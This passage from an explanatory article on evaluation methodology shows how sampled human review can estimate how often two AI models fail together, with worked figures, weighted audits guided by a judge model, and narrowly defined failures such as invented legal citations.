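Human review of a random sample avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose two models answer 10,000 items and agree on 9,000. Reviewers check 300 randomly chosen agreements and find that the shared answer is wrong in six.

The estimated error rate among agreements is 6/300, or 2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. Agreements make up 90% of the items, so the models give the same wrong answer on about 1.8% of all items, or about 180 items, with an interval from 0.7% to 3.9%.

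For yes-or-no questions, this is the complete joint failure rate. For other questions, the models can also fail with different answers, so reviewers need to sample the disagreements too. Suppose they check 200 of the 1,000:

| Finding | Number in the sample | Estimated share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both wrong | 6 of 300 | 1.8% |
| Disagreement, both wrong | 30 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Disagreement, only A right | 90 of 200 | 4.5% |
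| Disagreement, only B right | 80 of 200 | 4.0% |

The joint failure rate is 1.8% + 1.5%, or 3.3%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 5%. Model A fails on 7.3% of items and model B on 7.8%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.6%. P(B fails | A fails) is 0.45 and κ is 0.39. The 500 checks give the operator estimates of all the measures that normally require a full answer key.

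Many systems send a person only the items on which the models disagree, where at least one answer must be wrong. In this example, reviewing all 1,000 disagreements would take twice as many checks and would find none of the 180 or so items on which the models gave the same wrong answer. With yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so reviewing disagreements could never find a joint failure. Such a system also gives a false impression of improvement as the models become more alike. If the operator replaced B with a copy of A, there would be no disagreements to review, and every failure of A would go unreviewed.

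Reviewers' mistakes matter a good deal when real errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of right answers, about three of the six answers marked wrong in the sample would actually be right. A second reviewer can recheck all six with little effort. Missed errors are harder to find, and reviewers are more likely to miss one if they know that two models gave the same answer. Reviewers should therefore not be shown whether the models agreed, and they should not use a language model that might share the mistake.

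A judge model can help choose which agreements to audit, as long as every agreement has a known chance of selection. An operator might check one in ten of the agreements the judge doubts and one in a hundred of the rest. Each error found in the first group then counts as ten, and each error found in the second counts as a hundred. The second group is essential because it contains any errors the judge shares with the models.

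An audit also assumes that reviewers can agree on a verdict. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each example and found that language-model judges matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. For such items, an operator could have the same readers rate both models' responses and count how many reject both. If 4 out of 10 readers reject model A's response and 4 reject model B's, the number who reject both could be anything from 0 to 4.

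### Failures that anyone can check

Another option is to define failure more narrowly, so that whether a model failed has a definite answer even if the task as a whole doesn't. A reviewer or a program can check whether a cited source exists, whether a quotation appears in the document, or whether a text exceeds its word limit.

Suppose two models each answer the same 400 legal questions. Model A cites a non-existent case in 40 answers, model B does so in 50, and both do so on 18 of the same questions. If the failures were independent, we would expect five shared failures, so the observed number is 3.6 times what chance predicts, and P(B fails | A fails) is 0.45. The operator can calculate both figures without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

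The definition of failure has to cover answers that cite nothing. Such an answer can't contain an invented case, so the operator should either require a citation or count its absence as a failure. If she looks for errors by comparing the two models' answers, she should also separately count the questions on which both models invent the same case.

Narrow definitions of failure leave out much of what makes an answer bad. An answer may cite a real case that doesn't support its claim, or cite its sources correctly but omit the deadline that decides the matter. Overlap in one kind of failure is also a poor guide to overlap in another. For example, two models could invent cases on unrelated questions but misread the same statute.
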